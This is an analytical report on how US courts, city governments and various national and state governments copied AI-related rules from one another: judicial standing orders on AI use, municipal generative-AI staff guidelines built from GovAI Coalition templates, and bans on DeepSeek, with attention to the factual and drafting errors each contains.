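The Denton County District Courts' *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by October 2025, uses the same template but omits TensorFlow, which corrects part of the problem. It still lists OpenAI and introduces a new error, "Google Copilot", although Copilot is a Microsoft product. It also softens the warning that AI "often fabricates information" to "may fabricate information", but keeps the statement that the technology is "currently unreliable", which was by then more than two years old.

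Another Texas template, the *Standing Order on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also has variants. One version opens with the heading "The Duty Rests With The Lawyer/Litigant, Not the Robot". The Colorado County version replaces "Robot" with "Computer" and correctly attributes Copilot to Microsoft.

The mistaken product names probably did no harm, but another part of Ferguson's order could have harmed people representing themselves. It required even them to have a lawyer licensed in Texas verify anything AI had contributed, so someone who used a free chatbot because she couldn't afford a lawyer would have had to find one to check the result. Ferguson's court dropped the condition when it reissued the order in August 2024, and the form in the 394th Judicial District Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires only checking by "a human being".

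Each court had to correct its own form, and some had done so before Ferguson did. Wichita County's order of March 2024 has no such condition, and neither does the form in Judge Elizabeth Beyer's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from Bastrop County. But the Hudspeth County Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in one of Ferguson's five counties three weeks before his revision, still required a licensed checker. So did an order from Gray County that the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) cites as an example of a verification rule.

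### When all AI counts as generative AI

The main technical error in these orders is to treat all AI as generative. An early order by Judge Michael Baylson, for example, required filers to disclose if they had used AI "in any way". UNC Law Library points out that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order their search results for decades. Read literally, Baylson's order would therefore cover almost every brief by a lawyer who had looked up a case, and any brief run through a grammar checker.

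A program that ranks search results can't invent a case, because it only sorts documents that are already in the database. But it can rank the most important decision so low that a lawyer misses it, and certifying that every cited case exists doesn't reveal that mistake. If every filing has to carry a notice of AI use, the notice no longer helps a judge find the ones that need checking. Baylson has said that he is "not banning AI", according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. He is unlikely to punish anyone for using an ordinary search tool, but lawyers have to guess which uses he would punish.

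Defining AI doesn't always help. The 19th Judicial Circuit Court of Illinois' *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) defines AI as including any machine-based system that generates "text, recommendations, predictions, or decisions", which is about as broad as the definition in federal law. But the order's examples are mostly chatbots, and they include Google Bard, which Google had renamed more than a year earlier.

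Wichita County's order goes further still. The court was worried about software that transcribes conversations, so it prohibited the use of artificial intelligence anywhere in the courtroom or the court's offices. Read literally, this stops a lawyer from looking up a case on Westlaw during a hearing. The order also bans unauthorised recording and transcription, and that ban alone would have addressed the court's worry.

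### What is a "traditional" database?

Several judges saw that a rule on AI might accidentally cover legal research and wrote an exemption. In July 2023, Judge Michael Newman of southern Ohio banned the use of AI to prepare filings but exempted information from "legal search engines, such as Westlaw or LexisNexis", and from internet search engines such as Google and Bing. Judge Christopher Boyko of northern Ohio adopted the ban and exemption almost word for word that December. Both Ohio orders exempted Bing as a search engine, although it counted as a generative AI system in west Texas. Both descriptions were partly accurate because Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023.

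Legal databases changed in the same way. A Westlaw search used to produce a list of real documents, but Westlaw now also has AI-Assisted Research, and LexisNexis has Lexis+ AI, both of which write answers to legal questions. An exemption for "information gathered from" Westlaw or LexisNexis appears to cover those answers, although they come from the kind of technology the judges wanted to keep out. Denton County instead lists both products as generative AI and requires lawyers to verify the tools' output through "traditional (non-AI) legal sources". If ranked search counts as AI, only printed books clearly meet that requirement, though the court presumably means that lawyers should open the case and read it.

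In May 2026 a federal judge in Orlando issued the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It requires a certificate, under penalty of perjury, with every filing in the case. It exempts "the traditional use of Westlaw or LexisNexis" and of search engines including Google and Bing, but doesn't explain which uses are traditional. A filer who reads the AI-written summary above Google's search results might reasonably be unsure whether to disclose it. The order requires filers to resolve every doubt in favour of disclosure.

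The order describes traditional research as a form of AI that filers needn't disclose. A lawyer who has used only traditional research may therefore sign the prescribed certificate for filings made without AI, which states that AI was not used "in any way". She should be safe because she is following the judge's instructions, but she has to swear to a sentence that is true only under the order's special definition.

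The *AI Court Rules Tracker*, a dashboard by Elizabeth Guo, notes that exemptions for commercial databases may also disadvantage litigants without access to Lexis or Westlaw. A law firm could use an expensive AI assistant without disclosing it, while someone without a lawyer would have to disclose a free one.

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of northern California handled the distinction better in July 2023. He defined generative AI by its ability to produce new content, distinguished it from other AI, and asked readers to interpret his order reasonably as the tools changed. But he still exempted "traditional" uses of Lexis, Westlaw and Microsoft Word, all of which now offer generative features. One requirement in the Florida order avoids the problem by making filers read every case they cite. This catches both invented cases and real ones that don't support the argument, whichever program found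 them.

### Does a certificate add anything?

Grossman and Brown, who teach at the University of Waterloo, and Grimm, a retired federal judge, think most of these orders are unnecessary. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires anyone who signs a filing to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case without looking it up has broken that rule, whether or not they used AI. Lawyers also have professional duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court. The three critics question what another order would add if the existing penalties don't deter lawyers.

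They also argue that vague definitions leave lawyers unsure whether tools like Grammarly count, and that having to describe how they used AI may expose their strategy. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Grossman predicted that many lawyers would avoid AI. Grimm worried about lawyers who appear before several judges, each with a different order. The orders in the Northern District of Illinois, for example, differed widely. By April 2024 Fuentes was asking for disclosure of generative AI, Cole was asking for disclosure of any AI, and Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman had forbidden parties to draft their memoranda with AI. Judge Iain Johnston, in the same district, required only that people using AI obey the existing rules. The critics would prefer a public warning or a single rule for each court, adopted after public comment.

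Kang replied in the same article that lawyers facing sanctions kept claiming not to know that AI could produce false information, and his order was a way to tell them. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted to remind lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Casady (2023) reported in *Judge Starr’s AI Order Draws Praise* that lawyers in Texas had welcomed Starr's order for much the same reason.

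The judges are right that a penalty can't deter a lawyer who doesn't realise he is breaking the rule. The lawyer in Mata seems to have believed ChatGPT, and a warning could have stopped him. But the critics don't object to warnings, so the remaining dispute is whether signing a certificate works better than reading a notice. Nobody appears to have compared the number of fake citations in courts that require certificates with the number in courts that don't.

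Events since then have disappointed both sides. Grossman expected in early 2024 that fake citations would disappear as lawyers learned about AI's limitations, but Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (2025) reported that they continued. In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Denver ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 for unverified citations from ChatGPT, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026). The 2023 orders' warnings about invented cases therefore remain more relevant than their lists of products.

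The critics' article also contains a technical error. It states that OpenAI withdrew "its ChatGPT detection tool (GPTZero)" for lack of accuracy. OpenAI had withdrawn its AI text classifier, while GPTZero belongs to a different company. The article's footnote cites a news report about the right tool, so the mistake was probably made during writing. Johnston cites the article in his order, but only on whether new rules are needed, and he does not repeat the error.

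### Two retreats and many more orders

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule for its whole territory. Filers would have had to certify either that no generative AI program had helped draft a document or that a human had checked and approved the resulting text. Many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy. In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt the rule. A UNC Law Library article describes the proposal as a certificate that "no AI was used", omitting the word "generative", although the same article warns readers not to confuse AI with generative AI.

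Fuentes also changed his mind. Almost a year after issuing his order, he withdrew it as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. He may have done so in stages, since a tracker from the law firm Ropes & Gray lists an April 2024 version that still required filers to disclose AI use but not to name the tool. Both retreats followed from the argument that the rules duplicated existing duties. They did not correct any false statement about AI or bind other courts, and the federal court for western North Carolina issued its own certification order soon after the Fifth Circuit's decision.

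In February 2024 Law360 counted 23 standing orders, covering about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* is much larger, partly because it also includes state courts, individual decisions and sanctions. In June 2026 it had 660 entries on generative AI and 54 on any use of AI. It classed 145 entries as requiring disclosure or verification, 357 as suggesting caution and only five as prohibiting AI. By this count most courts specify generative AI, and only a minority use the broader, problematic wording. The figures don't show how many orders are in force or how many judges wrote their own.

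Federal judges are also using AI themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the courts studied and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. They preferred products built for lawyers, such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, to general chatbots. It is unclear whether an exemption for "traditional" databases covers the AI features in these products.

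About a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. The survey didn't cover what judges required of lawyers. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to respond, and only six of the respondents sat on appeals courts. Even so, the responses suggest that a lack of training is one reason why judges might borrow a colleague's description of the technology. Court administrators had provided no AI training according to 45.5% of respondents, and another 15.7% weren't sure. When administrators offered training, three out of four judges attended.

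## City and county AI policies built from shared templates

American cities began writing rules on chatbots in the same spring as the courts, but the cities' rules were for their own employees. Seattle's interim technology chief, Jim Loter, sent staff a cautious interim policy in April 2023, according to *Boston, Seattle Issue Interim Generative AI Guidance*. Boston's chief information officer, Santiago Garces, published more encouraging guidance on 18 May. He thought some employees were probably already using the tools, so it was better to guide them than to wait.

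In *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI*, Garces (2023) invited staff to experiment with the technology and told them to check its output, disclose its use, and keep sensitive or private information out of prompts. Beth Noveck of Northeastern University, who had helped develop the guidelines, praised them in *Wired* as a precedent for other governments.

San José, California, followed in July with a 23-page document. Wray (2023), in *San Jose's generative AI guidelines include public records reminder*, quoted the document's first rule: "All information you enter is subject to a Public Records Act (PRA) request." The Act gives Californians access to government records. San José reasoned that people at the AI companies could see whatever employees typed, so the law would treat that information as released to the public.

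### From 50 agencies to 900

San José's staff had also been asking vendors how their products handled privacy and data, but the vendors were reluctant to answer. *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's account of how it began, says officials elsewhere had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023. On 13 March 2024 the coalition published its first templates, which any government could adopt or adapt. They included an AI policy with "[Agency]" where the name should go, and the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their systems.

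Government Technology reported that the coalition had 550 member agencies by December 2024. By April 2026 it had more than 900 agencies and 3,000 individual members (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). San José's city council had just voted unanimously to let it become an independent non-profit.

Joining the coalition doesn't commit an agency to using its templates. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) set a target of 100 agencies adopting policies or practices based on the templates by March 2025. Slides the coalition presented that August mention policies its members had created from the templates, but don't give a number.

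The templates also reach governments through other bodies. In Washington State, MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* directs towns to the coalition and to guidelines the state wrote for its own agencies.

### What the 2025 study found

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation in Washington, DC, analysed the public AI policies of 21 cities and counties in 2025. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* summarises the results as five trends, the first being that local policies draw on federal, state and other local guidance. Maddy Dwyer, who co-wrote the study, went further in Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025), saying that localities had largely developed their policies by borrowing language and content from other governments and organisations. She thought this helped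 them, since "localities don't have to go at it alone".

This study provides more information about copying than any of the university studies. But the figures that Route Fifty reported from it don't show how much text was borrowed, or from whom. They cover other features of the policies. For example, 14 of the 21 made staff responsible for using AI appropriately, and at least a dozen dealt with disclosure.

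The number 21 has changed meaning as it has been repeated. A month later, Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption* (2025) attributed to CDT the finding that only 21 of roughly 22,000 cities and counties had public AI policies. The Benton Institute's summary gives 21 only as the number of places whose documents CDT analysed. The researchers may have analysed every policy they could find, but that would not be a count of every policy in the country.

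### One rule in six versions

Almost every city forbids staff to type confidential information into a public chatbot. The ban has changed little since 2023, but the reason given for it has changed repeatedly. The City and County of San Francisco's first version, *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023), warned that the companies behind the tools could view what staff entered. An archived copy, titled *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*, adds "and, in some cases, members of the public". The table shows how the rule appears in six other documents.

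| Policy | Reason for the ban | What was kept, changed or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, May 2023 | Companies "might" use prompts, and personal details "could inadvertently be shared with others" | The earliest of the six; staff who need to enter sensitive data can ask for a secure product |
| San José, July 2023 | Everything entered "is subject to" a records request | Similar ban, but with no "might" or "could" in the reason |
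| San José, September 2023 | Information "could be subject to" a request, the company may use it, and a breach may leak it | Ban kept, reason softened |
| Long Beach, January 2024 | "Everything you enter" is subject to the Public Records Act | Softening lost |
| San José, April 2025 | Information "may be subject to" a request | Ban lifted for tools issued by the city |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | Consumer tools "may store or reuse" information | "Members of the public" gone from the reason; a secure tool named |

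San José corrected its wording within ten weeks. According to the change log in the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023), the September edition "clarified applicability" of records requests. The correction did not carry over to the City of Long Beach's *Generative AI Interim Guidance*, published more than three months later. Its drafters may have worked from San José's July text or made the later wording stronger themselves. They certainly used San José's work, because they credit its Data Privacy Office for a framework on assessing risk. In that framework, information "may be subject to" the Act, so the Long Beach document contains both the stronger claim and the qualified one.

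Long Beach also used Boston's text without credit. Both documents say that if autocorrect changes the meaning of something we wrote, we are still responsible for it. The passage is 49 words long, and Long Beach changed only a comma to a semicolon. It ends with the odd statement that technology "does not excuse our judgment nor our accountability", which presumably means that it doesn't excuse us from using our judgment. Two drafters are unlikely to have written that phrase independently. Elsewhere Long Beach corrected Boston's grammar, changing "everything we do … are a reflection" to "is a reflection". Long Beach says the principles containing these sentences reflect what its staff said in a survey. That may be true, since drafters can use someone else's words to express what their colleagues told them.

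The public records section of the GovAI Coalition's original template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (March 2024), names the law and directs staff to follow existing procedures. It makes no claim about what a chatbot does with a prompt, so it avoids technical errors on that point.

### What happens to a prompt

The warning that whatever you type becomes public combines a claim about the law with two claims about technology.

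The legal claim is half right. A prompt that an employee writes for city business can be a public record, just as an email can. But a record can be subject to the Act and still be exempt from disclosure, as many medical and personnel records are. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, the local government blog of the University of North Carolina's School of Government, describes the same position under North Carolina law, where prompts and outputs are open to requests unless an exception applies. San José's original argument was subtler. The city seems to have had in mind a California rule that an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally can't later withhold it from others. Lawyers would have to settle whether text on a software company's server counts as disclosed, and the same question would arise for email that Microsoft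 or Google hosts.

One technical claim is that the AI company, or a thief, may see the prompt. This is true of any online service that stores what its users type. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

The other technical claim is that the model learns from the prompt. Long Beach tells staff that generative AI keeps what they enter "as part of its training and self-learning processes". Like Mount Sinai's definition of an AI tool, this wrongly implies that a chatbot changes itself during use. But the company may store the conversation and include it in the data for training a later model. That model might then repeat a passage from it, although this is much likelier for text that appears many times in the training data than for one clerk's memo. The risk is real, but it depends on what the company does with its stored conversations, and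 that varies by product:

- **Consumer products.** OpenAI has by default used ChatGPT conversations for training, and since April 2023 users have been able to turn this off. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until August 2025, when it began asking users to choose. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years.
- **Business products.** Vendors generally promise not to train on customers' data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI adopted this policy in March 2023 for software developers who pay to use its models, and later for its business editions. The vendor still receives the prompt and usually stores it for a time.
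- **Self-hosted models.** If a city runs a model with open weights, meaning published parameters that anyone can download, on its own machines, the prompts need not reach the developer at all. The city's own logs may still hold them, and records law still applies.

The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tells its employees that their data will not be used to train the underlying models if they log into Microsoft's Copilot with a city account, but that information they give to a public tool may be.

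People easily confuse opting out of training with preventing storage. In 2023 San José told staff that opting out of data collection meant that the system "will not keep the data you provide". Long Beach repeated the claim, but explained several pages later that when people opt out, ChatGPT keeps their conversations for 30 days before deleting them. OpenAI later replaced the setting with one that affects only training and leaves conversations in the user's history. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) give the new setting's name but keep the old sentence about what it does.

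The following month, the court in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the ChatGPT Team plan, which San José had begun buying for its staff that January, and employees could not have prevented this by changing their settings. It remained in force until September.

San José's revision also left other old claims in place. The 2023 summary warned that ChatGPT only used information up to 2021, which was reasonable then. By 2025 ChatGPT could search the web, but the city removed the date only from the summary and left it in a section on accuracy. Both editions also class a system as "probably AI" if you couldn't write out its entire algorithm because the maths is too hard or it would take years, a test that most payroll software would also meet.

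### A good ban with a bad reason

The ban is still reasonable despite these mistakes. A city that sends residents' health or tax details to a company with which it has no contract loses control over who reads them and how long the company keeps them. It may also break the law. Coates' Canons cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 48% of employees, not only those in government, said they had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools.

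When a policy gives the wrong reason for a ban, staff may misjudge whether the ban still applies after circumstances change. An employee who thinks the only danger is that the tool will train on the data may turn training off and then paste in a medical file. San José's policy carries a similar risk because it exempts city-issued tools from the ban on entering information unsuitable for public release, and that rule does not distinguish between a draft press release and a patient's record. Coates' Canons warns that even a business product may not meet the security requirements for health information, and it recommends San Francisco's guidelines as an example of setting different limits for different tools.

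Bans without an approved alternative are also hard to follow. According to another survey that Coates' Canons cites, 72% of American public-sector workers use AI at work, but only 32% of those users say they have a business-grade tool. Boston gave its staff a way to get one in 2023. San José had no agreements with the main chatbot companies that September, so an exception would have had no effect. By July 2025, the City and County of San Francisco's *GenAI Guidelines* (2025) named Copilot Chat as a secure option for most tasks. Cost should now be less of an obstacle for small towns. From October 2026, OpenAI dropped its monthly licence fee of $15 per user for eligible state and local governments, which still pay for usage, at half price.

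### "Impractical, illogical, or unnecessary"

The first recommendation in a School of Government post on Coates' Canons is "Don't just copy and paste." Its author had noticed that many state and local policies contain substantially similar terms, some of which "seem impractical, illogical, or unnecessary". The post accepts templates as a starting point, but is as wary of policies drafted by ChatGPT as of copied ones. It doesn't identify or count the policies it criticises, so the warning is an experienced reader's impression rather than a measurement.

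The GovAI Coalition's template policy has a sample list of prohibited uses that ends with "autonomous weapons systems". Few town halls are likely to be considering these, so a small town that bans them has probably left the sample list unchanged. The 2024 version had a margin note instructing agencies to replace the list with their own. The coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) keeps all six prohibitions, mostly still in square brackets, but omits the margin notes. The coalition's separate *AI Governance Starter Guide* still advises agencies to consider their own "red-lines".

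The definitions are a more serious problem, because both versions of the template contain the same two different definitions of "AI system". The opening section defines it as anything that operates wholly or partly using AI. The glossary defines it as any "system, software, sensor, or process that automatically generates outputs", such as decisions that augment or replace human ones, and doesn't mention AI. The glossary definition would seem to include smoke alarms, so an official who applied it literally could have to give them the risk review that the policy requires for every AI system.

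The coalition did fix another mistake. The 2024 version required staff to report harm from an AI system to the "CPO", but its list of roles included no such officer and made the chief AI officer responsible for privacy. Somebody had apparently replaced one title with the other and missed a few places. The 2025 version adds a chief privacy officer and sends the reports to the chief AI officer. Any agency that adopted the earlier text has to make the same correction itself.

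Coates' Canons particularly questions rules that make employees label work they produced with AI. It asks whether such a rule covers internal emails, a first draft that the employee has since rewritten, or a document that took dozens of prompts. Local governments don't usually ask staff to declare the other software they use, and the post suggests they consider whether to treat AI differently.

Boston had asked for disclosure of even minimal use, including the model's version, reasoning that this builds trust and may help colleagues catch errors. San José at first required a citation when a "substantial portion" of the final text came from AI, and left a working group to define the term. In 2025 it narrowed the rule for text to two cases: content generated entirely by AI, and content that sounds more like AI than like the city. The first case is workable, and useful for text such as an unreviewed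 machine translation. The second requires employees to recognise AI prose by its tone, and San José gives no evidence that they can.

### Could a small town write its own?

The coalition argues that its templates pooled work officials would otherwise have done alone, and that pooling was the only way to do that work well at the speed AI was changing. It promised "fill-in-the-blank" documents that would let "even the smallest towns" use AI responsibly. The argument is strongest for dealing with vendors. If companies were reluctant to answer questions from San José, a city of about a million people, they had little reason to answer a town of 2,000. A standard form that hundreds of agencies use is harder for companies to ignore, and their answers give the town facts about a particular product that a borrowed policy could not.

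The argument is weaker for the policy itself. The 2025 template gives duties to seven offices, including a chief information officer, a chief information security officer, a chief AI officer and a chief privacy officer. A small town may have one person for all four jobs, and the words "or equivalent" don't reduce that person's workload. The starter guide is more realistic about expertise, since it says that an agency's AI expert needn't know much about AI yet and can learn through the coalition. But the template defines "AI system" in two incompatible ways, and that same inexperienced person has to notice the conflict.

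Small governments would still gain little from writing their policies from scratch. An official with no technical staff could easily make worse mistakes than the coalition's, and nobody else would be reading her draft. The starter guide asks agencies to upload their finished policies to a shared repository so that others can learn from them. This makes it easier to compare policies and find mistakes, but it also gives rushed towns more policies to copy.

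## Government bans on DeepSeek: the app and the downloadable model

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a chatbot app on 10 January 2025 and a model called R1 ten days later. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Governments began banning it from official devices that month.

Prompts entered in DeepSeek's app or website, or sent by other programs through its application programming interface (API), go to the company, which stores them on servers in China. But DeepSeek also publishes its models as open weights, so an agency can run them on its own machines, even offline, and send the company nothing. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (2026) concludes that the two options "share a model name and almost nothing else". American cloud companies offer a third option by hosting the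 models themselves. Microsoft's Azure was already hosting two DeepSeek models by April 2025, according to Stoyanovich's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *DeepSeek* (2025).

"DeepSeek" can therefore mean a company, a family of models or an app, and an order that bans "DeepSeek" may not make clear which.

### The bans in order

The dates below come from the orders themselves where possible. Most of the others are from StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) and, for South Korea and Canada, Global Trade Alert's *Australia (Queensland): Prohibition to use DeepSeek on government networks and devices* (2025).

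| Date | Who | What the ban covers | Earlier measures cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Pentagon's IT agency | Access to the chatbot | None known |
| 31 January | Texas | "DeepSeek", on a list of software, applications and developers | Texas's TikTok ban |
| 4 February | Australian government | "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" | None known |
| 5 February | South Australia | As above, except open models run locally | Australian government's |
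| 5 February | Texas A&M University System | App, website and open model | Texas's list |
| 6 February | Queensland; several South Korean ministries | Queensland: same wording as the Australian government; South Korea: access to DeepSeek | Queensland: Australian government's |
| 7 February | Canada's shared IT agency | Use of DeepSeek (restricted) | None known |
| 10 February | New York | The app | None known |
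| 11 February | Virginia | The app and "any other application" by the company | Virginia's TikTok and WeChat ban |
| 19 February to 8 April | Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee, Arkansas, Oklahoma, Alabama, Kansas | DeepSeek, often with other Chinese products | Varies |
| 9 July | Czech cybersecurity agency (warning) | Products, websites and API, except open models run locally | Measures in ten countries and territories |
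| By August | University of Idaho | DeepSeek | Bans in over a dozen states |
| 11 September | Belgium | The DeepSeek system in federal services | Similar restrictions elsewhere |

The US Navy also told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. That wording is broad enough to include the weights. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that NASA told its employees not to use DeepSeek either.

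More than half of the states eventually banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from official devices. Maryland, Texas, Idaho and Virginia did so within ten days of one another in December 2022, while the first four state bans on DeepSeek were spread over 19 days. States therefore followed one another no faster with DeepSeek than with TikTok. But Texas banned DeepSeek three weeks after the app came out, whereas Americans had used TikTok for years before most states banned it. The Australian government restricted TikTok in April 2023, months after Texas did, but restricted DeepSeek only four days after Texas.

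Officials could move quickly because they already had the lists and the legal powers. South Dakota banned DeepSeek under a 2023 executive order. In Texas, Lamar University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* (2023), written for the TikTok ban, lists an update dated the day of the governor's DeepSeek proclamation. The Lamar document is almost identical to Texas State University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* (2022), which dates from two days after the governor's TikTok directive.

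On 3 March 2025 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, urged governors to ban the app from government equipment. At least six states did so in the following five weeks. Since these states were all responding to the same request, the timing of their bans is weak evidence of whether they copied one another.

### A list made for TikTok

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) added DeepSeek to the state's list of prohibited technologies and called all six new entries "apps". But the list had a single heading for software, applications and developers, as Texas A&M University's *Texas Prohibited Technologies* (2024) shows. The shared heading had caused little trouble with TikTok, because the app and its owner, ByteDance, have different names and had separate entries. DeepSeek's app, models and company share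 one name, so the name alone does not show which of them the state prohibited.

Two Texas university systems read the new entry differently. Five days after the proclamation, McLarty's *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* (2025) told the Texas A&M System that the state "has not clarified" whether it had banned the open model. McLarty presumed that "DeepSeek" meant the company and all its products, since the list covered developers, and he told members to block the model too. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* instead lists "DeepSeek (app)".

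McLarty's reading fits the heading better than it fits the purpose of the list. According to the Texas A&M University System's regulation, the state is worried about developers whose governments could make them hand over information "collected by the software". Downloaded weights collect nothing for DeepSeek. But the regulation also covers products that pose "a similar risk", so it's unclear whether downloaded models are included. More than a year later, neither the system's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) nor its FAQ mentioned downloaded models.

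The 2025 ambiguity in the old list was probably accidental, but Texas's next step looks more deliberate. In January 2026 the state added 26 names after a threat assessment by its cyber command (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026). Most are whole companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, which all publish open weights. Abbott's stated reason was still that adversaries "harvest user data", which explains a ban on their apps better than a ban on downloaded models run locally.

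Virginia's order shows more of its reasoning. The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) cites the governor's 2022 order against applications developed by the owners of TikTok and WeChat, and calls for "similar restrictions". It bans the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by" the company. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as an "application", because the order describes DeepSeek as a "large language model natural language processing chatbot", which does not separate the model from the service.

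The evidence in the order is mostly about the service. Researchers had found code in the app that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company. The iPhone version switched off a protection against sending unencrypted data, and DeepSeek had left a database with over a million lines of sensitive information exposed. Only the fourth item, tests by Cisco in which the model failed to block any harmful prompt, also applies to the downloadable model. Virginia probably meant to ban the service and reused wording from a case where a service was the only thing to ban. Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) applies the order that way, prohibiting the website and the app but sending researchers with downloaded models to the university's computing service for guidance.

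Other orders are harder to classify. Nebraska banned "applications, software, and platforms" created or owned by affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party, and "software" could easily include a model. Alabama banned the "platforms" DeepSeek and Manus, another AI product, partly because of Chinese "censorship and propaganda", according to Yellowhammer News' *Governor Ivey orders ban on Chinese-affiliated AI platforms from state IT systems*. That concern also applies to the model's weights, so a ban on the model would at least have been consistent with it.

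News reports also introduced errors. Gottheimer and LaHood asked governors to ban the app, but the Reuters story *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, carried by Fidelity, describes states as banning "the model". The Daily Texan, a student newspaper, mistakenly listed DeepSeek among "ByteDance-owned apps". StateTech and BGR both attribute Manus to Alibaba, but the start-up Butterfly Effect developed it. One may have copied the other, or both may have used the same faulty source.

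### The exemption for local models

Australia's states mostly took their wording from the federal government. The Western Australian government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) repeats the federal phrase in its title and cites the federal direction, as does Queensland's first policy. Neither policy exempts open models. New South Wales had acted earlier and for a less specific reason. Its customer service department told iTnews that it was treating DeepSeek like "many new and emerging applications" (*Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*).

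South Australia and Victoria were more precise. The Government of South Australia's *SACSF Ruling 4 Use of DeepSeek in the South Australian Government* (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* contain the same 32-word sentence, which exempts open-source language models if the "entire codebase is available for inspection", the model runs locally on a government system and "appropriate mitigations are in place". Either one state copied the other or both copied a third text, perhaps federal advice, so copying can spread correct distinctions as well as mistakes.

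Five months later the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, made a similar exception. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) excludes DeepSeek's open-source models if their "entire source code" is public and they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. The Czech government then banned DeepSeek's products from state devices with the same exception, and Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* repeats the exception almost word for word.

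The exemptions in the Australian and Czech texts share a questionable condition. DeepSeek has published its weights and the code needed to run them, but the data, processes and code used in training "remain opaque", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (2025). If the "entire" code includes the training code, no DeepSeek model qualifies. The drafters presumably meant only the code that runs the model, since the exemption would otherwise have no effect. Even so, the condition treats a language model like ordinary software. An expert can work out how ordinary software behaves by reading its code, but a language model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

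This could be a copied error. The Czech agency knew of Australia's measures, and both definitions extend to any "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary" or affiliated company. But that is standard legal wording. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Prohibited Technologies Policy* contains a similar list in a 2022 federal entry on the Russian security company Kaspersky. The demand for the entire code is better evidence of copying, but "open source" normally means that the code is public, so two drafters could have arrived at the condition separately.

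### Ten bans as evidence

In its warning, NÚKIB also cites measures in ten countries and territories as evidence. It argues that because the group is so varied, the concerns must follow from "an objective identification and evaluation of the risk". That would be a good argument if each government had investigated separately, but the list doesn't show that they had. The measures also differ. Italy and South Korea had DeepSeek removed from app stores, while most of the others restricted its use by government employees.

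Here the agency had plenty of its own evidence, including technical analyses of the iPhone and Android apps, so the count was only a supporting argument. Later bodies could still add the Czech Republic to their own lists. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system* (2025), Belgium's ban in September was preventive and followed similar restrictions elsewhere, though it also drew on a review of the AI tools in use across the federal services.

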